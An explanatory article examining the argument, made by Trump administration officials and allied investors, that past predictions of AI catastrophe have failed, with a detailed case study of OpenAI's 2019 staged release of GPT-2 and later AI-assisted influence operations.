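# The claim that predictions of AI catastrophe have already failed, and its use in policy

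## What officials said had failed, and when

The failed-predictions argument is that earlier warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) did not come true, so governments should give little weight to present warnings of catastrophe. The American official who made it most plainly was David Sacks, a technology investor then serving as White House special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency. On 9 August 2025, he wrote on the social network X that "Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*. "Doomer" is a mostly dismissive label for people who think advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparable disaster.

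Researchers, campaigners and the heads of some AI companies have asked governments for safety tests before release, new laws or a slower pace of development. These measures take time and money, and the worst of the harm they are meant to prevent lies in the future, so a count of past victims can't settle whether they are justified. Past forecasts are one of the few things that can be counted, and if the people who predict disaster have usually been wrong, a government has a reason to refuse their requests. President Trump, several of his advisers and a number of investors and commentators have given this reason, though their versions differ more than they first appear to.

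The warnings concern several different things. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. A fast takeoff is a jump from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence within days to months, driven by AI that improves itself. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control, or harm on a similar scale.

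A person can believe any one of these and doubt the rest. AGI could arrive and then improve slowly. A fast takeoff could end well. People could cause a catastrophe by misusing a system that falls short of AGI, for instance to build a weapon. Evidence that refutes a forecast about takeoff may therefore leave the estimate of catastrophic risk roughly unchanged or only slightly lower.

### The form of the argument

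Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. People who warn of AI catastrophe have made predictions about AI before.
2. Enough time has passed to check those predictions, and they were wrong.
3. People who were wrong before, or theories that gave wrong answers before, are likely to be wrong again.
4. So present warnings of catastrophe deserve little weight.
5. Measures that rest on those warnings have real costs, such as slower growth, a lead lost to China or a market closed to new companies.
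6. So governments should not adopt those measures.

Steps 1 to 4 concern belief, and steps 5 and 6 concern policy. A person can accept the first four and still reject the last two, since people buy insurance against fires they do not expect. A person can also reach step 6 by thinking that regulation would do more harm than good, however accurate the forecasters have been. Several of the officials below argued this way, so not everything they said against AI safety rules was a claim that predictions had failed.

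Step 3 can rest on the record of people or of theories, and the two need different evidence. An argument from people works only if the same people are making the new prediction, just as an employer discounts a referee's new recommendation because that referee's last three turned out badly. An argument from a theory must show that the theory implied an event by a certain time and that the event did not occur, and it hardly matters who is speaking. Sacks argued mainly from a theory in August 2025, while Trump argued from people in September 2026.

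### Before anyone in office spoke of failure

An earlier version of the argument came from outside government. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published the essay *Why AI Will Save the World* on 6 June 2023, when he held no public office. Andreessen (2023) argued that every important new technology, from electric lighting to the internet, had set off a moral panic, and that the alarm about AI was another. He cited the Pessimists Archive, which documents past panics of this kind, and added that the current panic was not even the first about AI. He conceded that many new technologies had led to bad outcomes, and that a panic did not show there was nothing to worry about.

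He objected to predictions of human extinction on different grounds. He called it a category error to think that AI would decide to kill people, because AI is mathematics and code and has no goals. He also complained that believers in the danger offered nothing that anyone could check: "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" This is hard to reconcile with what Sacks wrote two years later, because a warning that no observation could contradict cannot have failed. Both complaints can be fair if they are about different warnings, but anyone who makes both should say which warnings are untestable and which have been refuted.

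Andreessen also offered an explanation for why the warnings were so loud. Economists who study reform movements speak of "Baptists" and "Bootleggers", after the sincere campaigners for alcohol prohibition and the smugglers who made money from it. Andreessen sorted advocates of AI regulation into the same two groups, and cast the heads of AI companies as likely bootleggers because they would gain if rules kept out new competitors. *'Don't let the thought police suppress A.I.,' argues Marc Andreessen* (Gordon, 2023) reported his call for larger and faster development of AI tools and his attack on the case for guardrails. Ten days after the essay, he argued in a recorded conversation, *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (Andreessen and Casado, 2023), that the free market should decide the technology's future.

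Trump's second administration had an AI policy before any of its members publicly claimed that predictions had failed. Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety testing on his first day back in office, in January 2025, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. That order had told AI companies to test their models for safety and share the results with the government before release. Three days later Trump signed a replacement, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which in effect ended the testing requirement. The disappointing AI releases of the following summer came too late to have motivated these orders.

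Vice President JD Vance explained the policy to other governments at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. According to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he told them he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, which had been the theme of an earlier summit in the series. His most widely quoted line, "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", appears at the top of The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*.

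That is a dismissal of safety worries, and people often quote it beside the later statements as though it made the same point, but Vance gave different reasons. He argued that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit established companies, and that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also suggested, as Platformer reported, that companies asking for regulation might simply want to crush future competitors. None of these reasons depends on a failed forecast, so Vance went straight to step 5 of the argument above. Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, an approving opinion piece, quoted his caveat that he did not mean "that all concerns about safety go out the window".

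Vance made his own forecast in Paris, telling the audience that AI "will never replace human beings" and that industry leaders who talked about replacing workers were missing the point. Because "never" sets no end date, his forecast could be proven wrong but never confirmed. Loose forecasts that are hard to score therefore come from people who play down the risks of AI as well as from those who worry about them.

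### August 2025

The claim of failure arrived with GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days before Sacks's post. Expectations for the model were very high, and OpenAI had helped raise them. Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, recalled that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, was confident in January that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. By August he was saying that the term wasn't useful. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* describes a popular story that followed the release, that AI was bound to slow down. The article said policymakers would no doubt pick up this story, even though progress was still rapid.

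*David Sacks is correct*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, includes the full text of Sacks's post. The blog post's writer was pleased with GPT-5 and thought it counted against the more extreme scenarios, both destructive and utopian. Sacks wrote that the doomer narratives assumed a "rapid take-off" to AGI, in which the leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave its rivals "in the dust" and soon reach "a godlike superintelligence". He made three observations against this. The leading models were scoring about the same on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare them. Companies kept overtaking one another with each new version, which he thought should not be possible if one of them had achieved a takeoff. And models were growing more specialised, in coding, mathematics or personality, whereas the theory predicted one model that knew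 everything.

Sacks argued that if a takeoff had begun, one company would be pulling away from the others, and none was. If the first premise is true, it follows that no takeoff had begun. But that would show "the narratives were wrong" only if someone had predicted that the takeoff would begin by August 2025, and Sacks named no forecaster, document or date. He also qualified his opening line, writing that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change" and that nothing guaranteed that the capabilities of the leading models would stay so evenly spread.

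Sacks also called "apocalyptic predictions of job loss" as overhyped as AGI itself, arguing that models still needed people to set their goals, supply context and check their output. The evidence on employment was already in dispute that week. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, cited a survey by the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas that showed a 140% jump in layoffs in July, nearly half of them connected to AI and "technological updates".

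The policy in the post is milder than its first sentence suggests. Sacks praised the rivalry among five American companies building frontier models (the most capable models at a given time). He wanted more American companies to release open-source models, which users can run and adapt for themselves. He thought the most likely dystopia was one in which corporate and state power combined to use AI for censorship. He did not ask for any particular law or repeal, but the post implies a case for leaving the industry alone, because a regulator has less to do if several companies hold each other in check.

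Sriram Krishnan, a former venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, was blunter. In a post on X that same month, he described the "notion of imminent AGI" as "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Sacks had disputed a theory about how AI would develop, whereas Krishnan disputed how soon AGI would arrive, without saying what he meant by "imminent". GPT-5 gave anyone who expected AGI by the end of 2025 good reason to reconsider. But one underwhelming release from one company could only make forecasts of AGI by 2028 or 2030 less likely; it could not prove them wrong years in advance. Krishnan suggested that planning around AGI had done damage, but he did not propose a specific policy in response.

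Much of the confident talk of AGI in early 2025 came from companies selling AI, including Altman's OpenAI. A chief executive who says his company knows how to build AGI is making a promise to customers and investors as much as issuing a warning. If GPT-5 fell short of that promise, this reflects first on OpenAI, and on people who warn of catastrophe only to the extent that they relied on the same timetable.

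### From forecasts to motives

On 14 October 2025 Sacks, still in his White House post, offered a reason why the warnings continued. Replying to a message by Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending regulation to benefit the companies it covers. His accusation matches Andreessen's bootlegger theory, but names a specific company. Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025) that Sacks held Anthropic mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

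In November Sacks widened the charge, blaming public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" in a post described in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who had mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it. She traced much of their money to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to use evidence and reason to do the most good they can. By her count, those donors had put more than $1 billion into efforts to study or reduce existential risk from AI. Sacks also cited polling in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought the benefits of AI outweighed its harms, and he attributed the gap to "propaganda money".

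The funding is real and comes from a few donors, but the argument that it shaped public opinion is much weaker. China and the United States differ in their media, governments and recent economic history, so comparing their national averages cannot isolate the effect of one set of grants. Some of the money also went to work other than persuasion. Open Philanthropy, by far the largest of the funders on Weiss-Blatt's account, also pays for technical research at AI companies. Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people feared cheating, bias and lost jobs from AI, which are not the fears the billionaires talk about. He added that the fact that some wealthy people think a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it".

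Andreessen had conceded this in 2023, when he wrote that it was not enough to identify the actors and impugn their motives. If the warnings have failed, money or market advantage could explain why well-informed people keep making them. But someone has to show first that the warnings failed, so the claim about motives cannot replace step 2 of the failed-predictions argument.

By January 2026 Sacks was speaking mostly about the harm that pessimism about AI could do. At the World Economic Forum in Davos he called the doomer outlook a "self-inflicted injury" for the United States, as Bove reported in *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'* (2026). Sacks told his interviewer that America could lose the race if the states passed 1,200 different AI laws. A month earlier Trump had signed an executive order to weaken the states' AI rules. The argument about pessimism had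 by then become tied to a specific policy, the removal of state regulation, and no longer addressed which predictions had failed.

### July and September 2026

By the time officials returned to the theme in the summer of 2026, Sacks had left his post as AI czar for a seat on the Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, Platformer reported, and the White House had begun to intervene in the release of new models because it was worried by the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that Sacks objected in a late June post, saying that Trump had been right a year earlier to choose a pro-innovation strategy and warning that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril".

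Krishnan was also leaving his post, according to The Statesman's *White House AI Adviser Sriram Krishnan to exit role this month*. "There will not be an FDA for AI," he told the Financial Times in an interview published on 3 July and summarised in PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*. The FDA, the Food and Drug Administration, decides whether a new medicine may go on sale in the United States. Krishnan argued that a central agency of that kind would slow progress, because developers would need lawyers to get each release approved, and that none would be created under Trump.

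This was a statement of policy, made only weeks after the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its latest version of Mythos, and in PYMNTS's account it contains no claim about anyone's forecasts. Krishnan posted the words "effectively proven wrong" in 2025, in the week of GPT-5's disappointing launch, and not in this interview. Saying in July 2026 that events had disproved imminent AGI would have been a much bolder claim.

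President Trump joined in on Monday 14 September with a string of posts on his network, Truth Social. He was responding to a new wave of warnings that had followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, and to calls for restraint from leading figures in the industry. "I am the Hoax Buster", he wrote in one post, quoted in RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). He described the hoax as the idea that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World". In another post, quoted in Raw Story's *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse* (2026), he also called the claim that AI would take over the world a hoax. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, noted that Trump grouped these fears with the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments. Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!)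 PRESIDENT".

Calling a prediction a hoax is an accusation of deception, whereas a failed prediction may be an honest mistake. People can make that accusation before the predicted date has passed or anyone has checked the prediction. The posts of 14 September are therefore closer to what Sacks said about the Doomer Industrial Complex than to what he said about takeoff. Trump also wondered why the heads of AI companies would ever want regulation, which Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, identified as a main theme of the day. Andreessen would have answered that they are bootleggers, but they may also believe what they say.

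Sacks, whom news reports still called Trump's adviser on AI, was more restrained that week but made a similar argument. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in an interview that accompanies CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Two days later, he suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation, Hallas reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (2026). But he did favor some discipline for AI companies. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that he preferred product liability, under which a company pays for the harm its products do, to a system in which a government agency approves models in advance. In his view, companies that thought they should slow down were free to do so without asking for anything in return.

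Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings* (2026) reproduces a 21 September post in which Trump based the argument on the track record of the people warning about AI. He wrote that the same people who had said "We'll all be dead in twelve years because of Global Warming" were now saying that AI was going to kill us and that robots would attack. He added that the planet had been cooling, which NASA's own climate pages contradict. He concluded that he would not "stifle Growth" in something he called bigger than the Industrial Revolution. The Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies would "rein things in if we have to", and beyond that he would only encourage AI.

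Trump cited climate predictions that he said had failed as a reason to disbelieve warnings about AI. This argument depends on the same people having made both, but he named nobody. The AI warnings he was answering that month came largely from executives and researchers at AI companies, and he did not discuss their earlier views on the climate. He also cited no AI forecast that had failed.

Trump's post also differs from the August 2025 statements in how it treats the prospect of powerful AI. Sacks had called AGI overhyped, and Krishnan had said the idea that it was imminent had been disproved. Both were reassuring people partly by saying that the technology was less powerful, or further off, than the pessimists supposed. Trump instead promised to encourage "SUPER INTELLIGENCE", telling people that it was on the way and that America should get there first.

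### Which examples came from officials

The table sets out the main statements with the office each speaker held at the time.

| Date | Speaker and office | What had failed, in the speaker's view | Policy drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June 2023 | Marc Andreessen, investor, no public office | Past panics about new technologies in general | Let the free market decide AI's future |
| 11 February 2025 | JD Vance, Vice President | Nothing in particular; he dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" | Avoid excessive regulation |
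| 9 August 2025 | David Sacks, White House special adviser for AI and crypto | Fast takeoff by one dominant model; mass job loss | Rely on competition; more open-source models |
| August 2025 | Sriram Krishnan, White House adviser on AI | Imminent AGI | No specific measure |
| October and November 2025 | Sacks, same office | Nothing new; he attacked motives and funding | Resist state regulation |
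| 3 July 2026 | Krishnan, outgoing White House adviser on AI | Nothing | No federal licensing of AI models |
| 14 September 2026 | Donald Trump, President | AI takeover, which he called a hoax | No guardrail except a strong president |
| 21 September 2026 | Trump, President | Climate predictions by "the same people" | Encourage AI; law enforcement steps in if needed |

The third column shows only a few AI forecasts that officials declared wrong. Sacks named fast takeoff and mass unemployment, and Krishnan named imminent AGI, both in the same month, shortly after a single product launch. The other remarks concern costs, motives or the climate.

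In these remarks, the officials did not use the examples that readers are most likely to have seen elsewhere. Those include OpenAI's decision in 2019 to hold back the full version of GPT-2, an early text-generating model, for fear of misuse; the open letter of March 2023 that asked AI laboratories to pause for six months; and the fear that deepfakes, which are audio, images or video made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen, would upset the elections of 2024. These examples come from commentators who argue along the same lines, and it would be unfair to attribute them to the officials. The commentators' examples do have the advantage that each involves something identifiable people wrote or did at a known time, whereas "Doomer narratives" has no author or date.

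### Four questions to put to each case

Suppose an engineer says a bridge will fall by June. If it is still standing in July, the engineer was wrong. But suppose the engineer had said that the bridge could fall if lorries above 40 tonnes used it, or had asked the council to close it for an inspection. The bridge still standing in July would be much weaker evidence against either of these, because the heavy lorries may never have come or the council may have set a weight limit. Someone who reports all three as "the engineer said the bridge would fall" is counting two reasonable statements as failed predictions.

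Whether a warning has failed depends on whether it was a dated prediction, a conditional warning or a request. A dated prediction is a claim that a specific event will happen by a specific time, so anyone can check it when that time comes. A conditional warning is a claim that harm could follow if somebody builds, releases or fails to regulate something, without a date for the harm. Time alone does not refute it, although it becomes less credible if the condition holds for years and no harm comes. A request asks for action, which may be wise or foolish, but it contains no prediction that could fail.

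Who made the warning matters for step 3. A journalist's headline may be much stronger than the document it reports on, and a chief executive's boast about AGI is poor evidence of what safety researchers expected. If the argument is about a person's credibility, that person, or at least someone who relied on the same reasoning, must have made the earlier mistake.

People who argue that predictions have failed tend to assume that the predicted event did not happen, but that needs checking as much as the rest of the argument. An event can happen late, in a milder form, or where few people were looking. A forecast whose date is still in the future has not failed, however unlikely recent news may have made it.

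A predicted harm may have failed to occur partly because the warning prompted precautions. For example, a company may have held a product back, a platform may have removed forgeries, or voters may have heard enough to be suspicious. Forecasters can abuse this defence by crediting precautions whenever a predicted disaster doesn't happen. It should count only where somebody can identify the precaution, show that it came in time, and give some reason to think that things would have gone worse without it.

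## GPT-2 and the model called too dangerous to release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, and people who think AI warnings have a poor record still cite the announcement as an early false alarm. GPT-2 was a language model, a program that learns patterns from text and uses them to write its own. OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory, trained it to predict the next word on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. GPT-2 could continue a user's opening sentence for a page or more as a news report, a story or a product review.

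GPT-2 was a poor writer by the standards of 2026. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's blog post announcing the model, reported that it wrote reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit. It did worse on technical subjects and sometimes described fires burning under water. The trend impressed its developers. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later at Anthropic, recalled that the team had watched performance jump as the model grew. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) wrote that they looked at GPT-2 and saw all the successors that anyone could build by making it bigger.

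### What OpenAI wrote

OpenAI first listed some helpful uses, such as writing assistants and better speech recognition. It then introduced four harmful uses with the words "We can also imagine": misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, automated production of abusive or faked social media posts, and automated spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). It gave no date, scale or probability for any of them. Its firmest claim was that this kind of technology was making fake content and disinformation campaigns cheaper, so the public would have to become more sceptical of what it read online.

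The company withheld the full model's weights (the learned parameters needed to run it), the training code and the dataset. It published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code to generate text with it. It knew other researchers could reproduce the work, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of the field, describes the aim as gaining time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

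OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It asked governments to monitor the social effects and growing capabilities of AI more systematically, and a footnote suggested that politicians might consider penalties for misuse. The post does not use the word "dangerous" or mention extinction, loss of control or any other catastrophic risk.

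### Where "too dangerous" came from

The phrase can be traced to a Guardian headline from the day of the announcement, which survives in a Slashdot repost, *New AI Fake Text Generator May Be Too Dangerous To Release*. The headline ended with "Say Creators", which attributed the judgment to OpenAI. A day later, Nieman Lab's *A new AI fake-news generator may be "too dangerous to release"* (2019) put the phrase in quotation marks, as though somebody at the company had said it. TechRadar's *AI news-writing system deemed too dangerous to release* dropped the "may be". By November, The Verge's *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous to share* (2019) stated outright that the company had said it.

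OpenAI's staff did contribute to the story that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release. According to The Week's *What makes OpenAI's text robot 'malicious'?*, OpenAI's vice president of engineering, David Luan, told Wired that someone with malicious intent could use the system to produce "high-quality fake news". Clark was more tentative. In remarks published in BetaNews' *Fake news*, he said that OpenAI had to experiment to learn what the model could do, and that many outsiders were better at imagining malicious uses.

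The headline summarizes the decision fairly, since OpenAI withheld the model because it judged that possible misuse made release too risky at the time. But the headline omits the company's doubt about its own decision and, more importantly, the kind of danger OpenAI had in mind. The company was worried about spam, fake news and online abuse, while "too dangerous to release" could also describe a weapon.

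### Nine months in four steps

In February OpenAI promised to discuss its strategy again in six months, but it did not promise to release the full model. In May it adopted the name "staged release" for publishing a model in steps, smaller versions first, while watching for misuse. OpenAI's follow-up paper, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), sets out the sequence.

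| Month in 2019 | Largest version open to the public | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Published the technical paper and sampling code |
| May | 355 million | Shared the two larger versions with selected partners; published sample outputs from all four sizes |
| August | 774 million | Published the first version of the follow-up paper |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | Published the final paper and a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

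OpenAI's posts at the time give slightly lower parameter counts for some of these models, such as 345 million for the May version. The company justified each step partly by what others could already do. In May it argued that many groups could train a model as good as the one it was about to release. In August, OpenAI planned to publish the full version within a few months, unless misuse of the 774-million version or a partner's findings changed its mind.

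Meanwhile, other people were copying GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, replicated the model and planned to publish it, but decided against it after talking to other researchers. Two researchers at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. By November, Solaiman and colleagues conceded that secrecy was no longer workable, because motivated people could reproduce the results whatever OpenAI did.

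### What the researchers found while they waited

The delay gave outside researchers time to test how convincing GPT-2's text was. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, working with Cornell University, gave the three larger versions of the model the first paragraph or two of a New York Times article and had each write 20 continuations. They showed readers the three or four most readable continuations from each version. Readers found those from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. The figure was about 75% for the two largest versions, statistically similar to that for genuine New York Times articles.

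Those numbers overstate the model's ability, because a person had discarded most of its output. Kreps and McCain therefore ran a second study with an automated process, which is closer to how a spammer would work. It showed a smaller gap between the two largest models than between the 355-million and 774-million versions, and the full model's advantage was mostly in its best outputs, not its average ones. So the last step of the staged release added less risk than the step before it. More worryingly, the study also found that many readers noticed factual errors in the fake stories but explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

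Software did better than people at spotting machine-written text. A simple detector identified the smallest model's text with 88% accuracy and the full model's with 74%, where guessing would score 50%. OpenAI's best detector, itself based on a language model, reached about 95% on the full model. Short passages were harder to detect, and training GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews cut one simple detector's accuracy to 76%. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and found that it picked up each ideology fairly quickly. An existing detector missed most of the text it produced, although the detector almost never mistook human writing for a machine's.

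Solaiman and colleagues reported that OpenAI had found no direct misuse of GPT-2 in publicly accessible forums. Its staff saw people discussing misuse, but those people showed little technical understanding, and their interest had declined by mid-May. OpenAI thought press coverage had prompted the discussion. Nine months after the announcement, it conceded that threats from less skilled attackers were "not as immediate as we previously thought".

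The paper acknowledged that this kind of monitoring could not rule out misuse by governments or sophisticated criminals, who do not plan their work in open forums. It also contained a better forecast than the original post. It said that producing convincing messages in bulk still took a lot of human supervision, and that the serious threat would come when somebody built an easy interface that unskilled people could use, though it was hard to predict when that would happen. ChatGPT gave the public such an interface three years later.

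### The critics and Clark's reckoning

Clark remembered three complaints about the February announcement: that it was odd marketing for a trinket, that it broke with academic norms and the openness in OpenAI's name, and that its young authors were making claims about a world they didn't understand. The Next Web also complained of hype and suggested that an honest headline would have been "OpenAI improves machine learning model for text generator". It noted that OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under embargo, but accepted that this was normal practice. OpenAI's post also ended with a job advertisement. None of this shows that OpenAI's worry was insincere, because a company can be worried about its product and still be glad of the attention.

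Critics of closed science had a more practical complaint, that outsiders without access to a model cannot check its makers' claims or build defences against it. Rowan Zellers and colleagues, who built a rival fake-news generator called GROVER, argued that large models should be released because they were useful for detecting machine-written text. OpenAI answered that release would also help the people producing the fakes, and that no detector was foolproof. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) lists staged release as a tactic that some still recommended, but it also reports that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer first offered access to a hosted version.

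In June 2024, Clark reviewed the four misuses and wrote that all of them had happened. OpenAI had seen them as "imminent and significant", but they had mostly happened with much better systems released far later, and had so far been less significant than the team expected. The most disruptive use of language models had probably been one that OpenAI didn't list, the mass production of low-grade content by people trying to make money online.

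Clark thought the team had gone wrong by asking what an evil version of OpenAI would do with the technology, because few groups had OpenAI's skills and abuse spread only when the tools became simple. He also thought the team had run too few experiments. For example, it studied how people responded to synthetic news but had no experiment to back up its warning about impersonation. He suspected that the slow release had even backfired by provoking others to build and publish similar models to prove OpenAI wrong.

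Withholding a model can delay its spread only briefly when the cost of training falls as fast as it did for GPT-2. Clark put that cost at no more than $100,000 in 2019 and at $250 to $500 by 2024. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) gives a lower figure for 2024, around $20.

Clark's conclusion about policy is the part of the essay that most damages the case for strict rules. He wrote that forecasters like him had a poor record of predicting the timing, scale and severity of harms, and that this was a serious problem when they used imagined risks to justify present policy. He said he increasingly disagreed with proposals to license AI developers or halt AI development worldwide, because governments rarely give up powers once they have them. He still supported the 2019 request that governments track what AI systems can do. Sixteen months later, Sacks replied to a message from Clark by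 accusing Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators.

### AI-written propaganda since 2024

Clark's essay appeared days after OpenAI first announced that it had shut down covert influence operations on its service, as Michigan Public reported in *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations tied to Russia, China and Israel* (2024). Since then, OpenAI has regularly published accounts of the kinds of abuse it imagined in 2019. The ten cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) included comment spam apparently from the Philippines, a likely job scam from Cambodia, and covert influence attempts with possible links to Russia and Iran. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes romance scams and four covert influence cases.

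The people responsible mostly use AI to speed up work they were already doing. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025) describes groups adding AI to their existing tools rather than building new operations around it. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a case in which operators invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. They also had ChatGPT write code to automate logins and manage their accounts across several platforms. This is similar to the automated social media content OpenAI had described, except that the operators also used AI for clerical work.

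Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw signs of a long-running and well-resourced effort by Chinese law enforcement to silence critics. ChatGPT refused when a person connected with that effort asked it to plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister.

The most informative cases are the two that OpenAI disclosed on 8 October 2026 in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (2026). The Russian operation targeted Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Its operators ran a fake research institute, the Social Research Center, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reported that the operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and that some of their claims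 spread far enough to draw official denials. OpenAI rated the operation Category 5 for impact, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

The operation seems to have relied little on language models to persuade people, so that rating supports the 2019 warning less than it first appears to. The Russians used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them creating campaign material with it. Much of what the institute published was original research by its unwitting employees. The operation's reach depended heavily on a front organisation and hired people, methods that propagandists could have used decades ago. The forged documents are the main exception. Some of the success stories also come from the operators' own reports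 to their superiors, in which they had reason to exaggerate.

The Iranian operation was closer to what OpenAI had imagined. Its operators posed as seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). They also posted AI-written comments on social media in bulk, the part of the campaign that relied most on mass-produced text. The articles ran in about a dozen outlets, but by Antoniuk's account the comments seemed to draw little attention.

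Nearly all of this evidence comes from one company, OpenAI, observing its own customers. OpenAI cannot see what people do with models they run on their own machines, and it catches only the operators who make mistakes, so the true volume of AI-written propaganda is certainly higher. A campaign with a huge public effect is less likely to have gone unnoticed, although nobody can rule out one whose source remains hidden. The evidence so far suggests that the main obstacle for written propaganda has always been getting people to read and believe it, and making propaganda easier to write doesn't solve that problem.

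### "A huge nothing burger"

GPT-2 came up again in public debate in April 2026, when Anthropic held back its model Mythos because of its hacking abilities. On 10 April the hosts of All-In, a podcast that Sacks presents with three other investors, discussed whether the decision was caution or marketing. One host compared Mythos with GPT-2, which he said was "supposed to be the end of days" and was expected to unleash a torrent of spam and misinformation. He said GPT-2 "was a huge nothing burger" after a release spread over six or nine months.

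The speaker was Chamath Palihapitiya, not Sacks. StationLM's *Anthropic's $30B Ramp, Mythos Doomsday, OpenClaw Ankled, Iran War Ceasefire, Israel's Influence* (2026), a machine transcript of the episode, has no speaker labels, but the moderator addresses the question to Palihapitiya by name just before the passage, and the man who answers then says that Sacks is right. Sacks had just accused Anthropic of repeatedly frightening people to market its products, though he said he thought the concern was legitimate in this case. Palihapitiya is an investor and not an official, but Axios (2026) reported that his opinions carry weight in the White House, so the comparison may well have reached officials.

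His account is half right. OpenAI did warn about spam and misinformation, and its staged release ended uneventfully, but "end of days" is his own addition. The All-In (2026) show notes link to OpenAI's original post, in which the company said it was unsure whether it had made the right decision.

Later in the year, John Thickstun's *Be skeptical of OpenAI's rogue hacker agent story* (2026) used the same case against OpenAI. It argued that when the company proclaims how dangerous its AI is, investors hear how powerful it is, and gave GPT-2 as an early example. Like Sacks's charges against Anthropic, this argument is about motives and does not settle whether the warning was wrong.

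### How far the GPT-2 warning failed

The February 2019 post gave a conditional warning and made a modest request that governments monitor AI. It contained no dated prediction that anyone could mark wrong, but this is a limited defence, because Clark has since said that the team thought the harm was imminent. Unlike the engineer's warning in the bridge example, which might never have been tested, this one was tested when OpenAI published the full model in November 2019. The feared harm did not follow, so the warning was wrong about GPT-2. It did identify the ways later models would be abused, though it has so far overestimated how soon the harm would come and how bad it would be.

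Palihapitiya's argument is stronger than Trump's on who gave the warning. Trump spoke of "the same people" without naming any, whereas Clark and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, helped write the GPT-2 post. Someone who heard Anthropic's warning about Mythos in 2026 could reasonably remember that some of its leaders had overestimated the danger of a model before. They had misjudged how quickly strangers would abuse a text generator. That is a reason to ask for evidence when they next predict misuse, since OpenAI offered little of it in 2019.

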